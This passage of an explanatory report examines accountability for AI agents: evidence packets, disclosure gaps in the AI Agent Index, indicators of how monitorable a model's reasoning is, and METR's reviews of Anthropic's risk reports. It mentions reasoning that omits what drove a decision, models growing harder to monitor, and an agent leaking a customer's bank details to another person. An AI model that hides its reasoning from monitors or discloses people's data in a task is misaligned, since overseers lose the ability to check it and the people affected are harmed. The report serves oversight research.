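| Part of the packet | Contents in the email case |
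|---|---|
| Summary of the plan, with key decisions and rejected alternatives | Find the customer's file, check the refund, write to her; rewrite the email after the block |
| References to evidence | Identifiers and hashes of the customer's file and the refund record |
| Tool traces: inputs, outputs and errors | The database query and its result, the refund lookup, both attempts to send the email |
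| Policy and fairness results | The block on the first draft; any measured difference in how the agent treats groups of customers |
| Signatures and timestamps | Signatures for the agent and the company; when the run began and ended |
| Resource use | Energy, carbon emissions and number of computing steps |

This would answer much of what the investigator wanted to know. The tool traces would show that the bank details came from the database, and the policy results would show that a check had blocked the first draft. But none of the six parts records human approval, so the company would have to add the employee's click.

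Raza and colleagues also describe a gate that checks the packet before the agent's decision takes effect:

1. The software assembles the packet from the traces of the run.
2. It stops if the packet lacks a signature or the hashes do not match the traces.
3. It stops if the agent's actions depart too far from its plan. Agreement between the two must reach a threshold, τ.
4. It stops if the measured gap between groups of people is larger than a tolerance, ε.
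5. Otherwise it stores the packet and releases the decision. If any check fails, it alerts a person and reverses what the agent did.

The email with the bank details would probably pass the gate. The signatures and hashes would be in order, the agent wrote to the customer as planned, and a gap between groups can be measured only over many decisions. The gate tests whether the record is sound and the agent kept to its plan, but here the plan itself led to the disclosure. The last step would not help either, because the company cannot unsend emails.

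The different versions of the packet are a good idea, since an auditor needs signed traces and a rejected applicant needs plain language. But Raza and colleagues mainly envisage giving affected third parties aggregate information, such as reports on whole populations, and a way to appeal. The second person on the account is one of these third parties, and would not learn from a report on the agent's average behaviour that a stranger had received their bank details.

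Raza and colleagues left building the packet and testing it with users to future work, so it is unknown whether one would help a rejected applicant notice that the agent had opened the wrong file. They also found major gaps in existing methods for communicating uncertainty and explaining which of several agents was responsible. In a 2021 experiment with simpler systems, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A neat, signed packet could have the same effect, especially if its summary of the plan comes from the model's own reasoning, which may omit what drove the decision.

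### What developers publish about their agents

People choosing an agent or studying agents in general need information about products rather than single decisions. The AI Agent Index records how much of this information is public. Its latest edition covers 30 widely used or commercially important agents as of 31 December 2025. According to the index's *Further Details*, seven experts filled in 45 fields for each agent using only public sources, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the results. Only four responses contained substantive comments.

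Researchers compiling the *2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 198 of its 1,350 fields, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The gaps were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with other systems. The index itself, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, reports that 135 of 240 safety-related fields were empty. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and there was no information about third-party testing of 23 agents.

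Thirteen of the agents had what the Index calls frontier levels of autonomy. Developers published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of these: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Tests of the underlying model are a poor substitute. Leon Staufer, who led the work, points out that important behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. In the email case, the model's safety results would not cover a database tool that returned whole files.

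The Index measures disclosure, so an empty field does not prove that a company skipped a test. It is also nearly a year old, and several of the products have changed since. But the empty fields still matter to a company that wants to buy an agent, because it can't compare tests that developers keep private. Most of the agents run on models from a few large developers, with other companies' software on top, and the Index concludes that no single party is clearly responsible for the result.

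### Five indicators for readable reasoning

Davies and Bearman, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examined a narrower kind of disclosure, about how well monitors can use a model's written reasoning. They started with 21 things a developer could report and scored each from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as how informative it is and whether outsiders could verify it. They then chose five indicators, one for each condition that monitoring depends on, and checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. They gave all three companies the same mark on each indicator.

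| Indicator | What a developer would report or provide | Mark for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified third parties | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy) | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the reasoning reflects the computation | Partial |
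| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full |

Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five indicators is feasible because each is already reported by at least one developer, though none reports all five. That reason holds only if partial reports count, since uplift is the only indicator that any of the three developers reports in full. A report can be marked partial because the developer tested only one kind of task, or provided summaries of reasoning instead of the raw text.

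Their choice of indicators also involved judgement. One researcher assigned the scores and another reviewed them, with comments from about ten outside experts. Naturalness and reasoning length both scored 18 out of 25, and the researchers chose naturalness because it measures readability more directly. They added design details to the first indicator, even though these scored lower, because a model that still writes its reasoning may no longer depend on it.

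Davies and Bearman deliberately don't say which tests developers should use, so that companies can adopt better ones and have less chance to train for a known test. But the results may not be comparable, and Davies and Bearman complain that developers define and measure these properties differently. If each company kept using its own test, it could show whether its models were becoming harder to monitor, but readers could not tell which company's models were easiest to monitor.

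Disclosure may not change what companies do. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, drew heavy criticism and released it anyway. Still, outsiders know about the decline in monitorability because OpenAI published it. Without qualified access to the raw reasoning, they can't check the figures or find out whether another company has failed to report a similar decline.

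### What METR saw that the public did not

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how much a reader's conclusions can depend on what a company withholds. The report assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, its 186 pages cover three dangers: misaligned models, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave METR a fuller one.

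Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

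Some of the examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor missed could help someone evade it. But a careful member of the public who read everything available would have come away with too favourable an impression.

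This was a light review. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Readers can learn this because METR attaches a statement about redactions to its reviews. It also attached one to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

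Anthropic also supplied extensive internal data for a second, deeper review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports that the review took about 11 weeks and included interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could present its estimates, so outsiders can't fully check the calculation.

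### Embedded evaluators and compulsory investigations

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. According to a Reuters report on NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

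Anthropic plans three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is at this level.
- Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
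- The highest level, which only METR has, adds employee-like access.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that redactions are limited to matters such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. These terms improve on those of the October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

METR's team cannot see customer data, however. Anthropic has good reason to protect this data, but the transcripts of customers' agents are full of it. The team can investigate agents that Anthropic uses internally, but it probably could not read the run that leaked someone's bank details. Model architecture is also off limits by default. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic as saying that it would "generally seek" to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, while warning that leaks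 are a serious danger. Anthropic's decision about whether to share could matter a great deal if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Bank supervisors get their powers from law, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes a finding, which weakens Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks.

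Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can't make Anthropic fix its monitoring. But METR's reviews are evidence that it provides some check. It can inform people outside the company, and it published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic's monitoring while Anthropic still had a veto. Nobody can tell from the published reviews how much METR's wish to keep its access affects what it investigates.

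OpenAI controlled much of the investigators' access in the Hugging Face investigation, and critics wanted something closer to how air accidents are investigated. The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel witnesses and companies to supply evidence. In return, litigants cannot use the Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use the facts it collects. This gives airlines less reason to hide mistakes, but victims have to prove their cases without the Board's conclusions.

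Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them and appoint independent experts, whom the company does not choose, to do the work. But these powers are for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks, so they are unlikely to help someone with a complaint about a single email.

### How good are the reasons for secrecy?

Publishing the transcript in the email case would expose the bank details again and reveal the customer's dispute, which is a strong reason to keep it from the public. These risks are a weak reason to refuse the second person on the account, who is asking about their own data, because the company can remove information about other people. The GDPR's preamble states that protecting others' rights should not lead a company to refuse all information.

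The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, while investigators want detailed logs kept for years. These aims conflict only partly, because the AI Act requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, and the GDPR lets companies retain data needed for legal claims. Under the new Product Liability Directive, victims generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A company could therefore justify keeping the log of a disputed run for years, but probably not the full text of every customer's conversation in case somebody complains. If it keeps only the logs of runs that an alarm has flagged, it will delete the evidence of harm that nobody noticed at the time.

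Logs attract attackers, and each extra copy is another target. If five organisations hold copies and each has a 2% chance of a break-in every year, the chance that at least one copy leaks is 9.6% a year, assuming the risks are independent. This is a good argument against sending logs to every interested party, but not against letting outsiders read them on the company's own machines, as METR's staff do at Anthropic.

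Other developers can use a model's raw reasoning to train their own models, and the reasoning sometimes includes dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. These are sensible reasons not to offer raw reasoning to every customer, but they apply much less to a single complaint, because one transcript is of little use for training. OpenAI's limit of thirty direct quotations in the published Hugging Face report is hard to justify by the risk of copying, though quotations could reveal other things, such as how OpenAI had trained the model.

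**Trade secrets about training.** NDTV reports that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. No general rule resolves the conflict between protecting this information and disclosing it. Under the procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an authority or court sees the secret and decides what must be disclosed, which seems better than leaving the decision to the company. But the procedure applies to explanations owed to individuals, not to METR's estimates of how fast Anthropic is improving its models.

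### Sharing part of a record

Companies can often protect a secret without withholding the whole record. Each way of doing so loses something.

| Method | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The sequence of events and most of the text | The hidden evidence, and sometimes the point of what remains |
| Tiered access | The full record, for a few trusted readers | The public's ability to check those readers' conclusions |
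| Cryptographic commitment | Proof that nobody has changed the hidden parts since the commitment | Any way to judge whether the hidden parts matter or were true |

How a company redacts can matter as much as how much it removes. If it blacked out every name and account number in the email case, a reader could not tell that the agent had sent one person's details to another. Replacing them with consistent labels, so that "account B" always belonged to "person B", would keep the agent's mistake visible. Consistent labels are riskier in a long transcript, because someone who knows the people involved may recognise them from the remaining details.

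Air accident investigators use a form of tiered access for cockpit recordings. US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to release the recordings, but the Board publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. This preserves some of the pilots' privacy while letting the public learn what was said before the crash. People accept the arrangement partly because the airline doesn't choose the excerpts. An AI company could similarly let an independent body choose which passages of an agent's transcript to publish.

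A company can commit to a log entry, just as it can to a model's weights, by publishing a hash of it and revealing the entry later if it has to. But a plain hash can reveal a short entry. If a field can contain only "approved" or "not approved", anyone can hash both and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number, r, to each entry, m, and publishing the hash c = H(r, m), so that nobody can test guesses about m without knowing r.

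If the company commits to each field separately, it can also prove that a redacted record is otherwise genuine. Suppose a log entry has 20 fields, and the company signs a single hash of all 20 commitments. It can then give an auditor 12 fields with their random numbers, and only the commitments for the other eight. The auditor can check that the 12 are original and that exactly eight are missing. If a court later orders the company to reveal a withheld field, such as the approver's name, the company has to produce the original value or admit that it no longer can.

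All this depends on someone having the power to order the company to reveal it. In the email case, the second person on the account can complain to a data protection authority. Under the GDPR, the authority can require the company to hand over the personal data and other information needed for the investigation, including the transcript if the company kept one. The authority could then establish what happened without publishing the bank details again. A small business that lost money because another company's purchasing agent misread an order would usually have no such authority to turn to, and would have to go to court or accept the other company's version of events.
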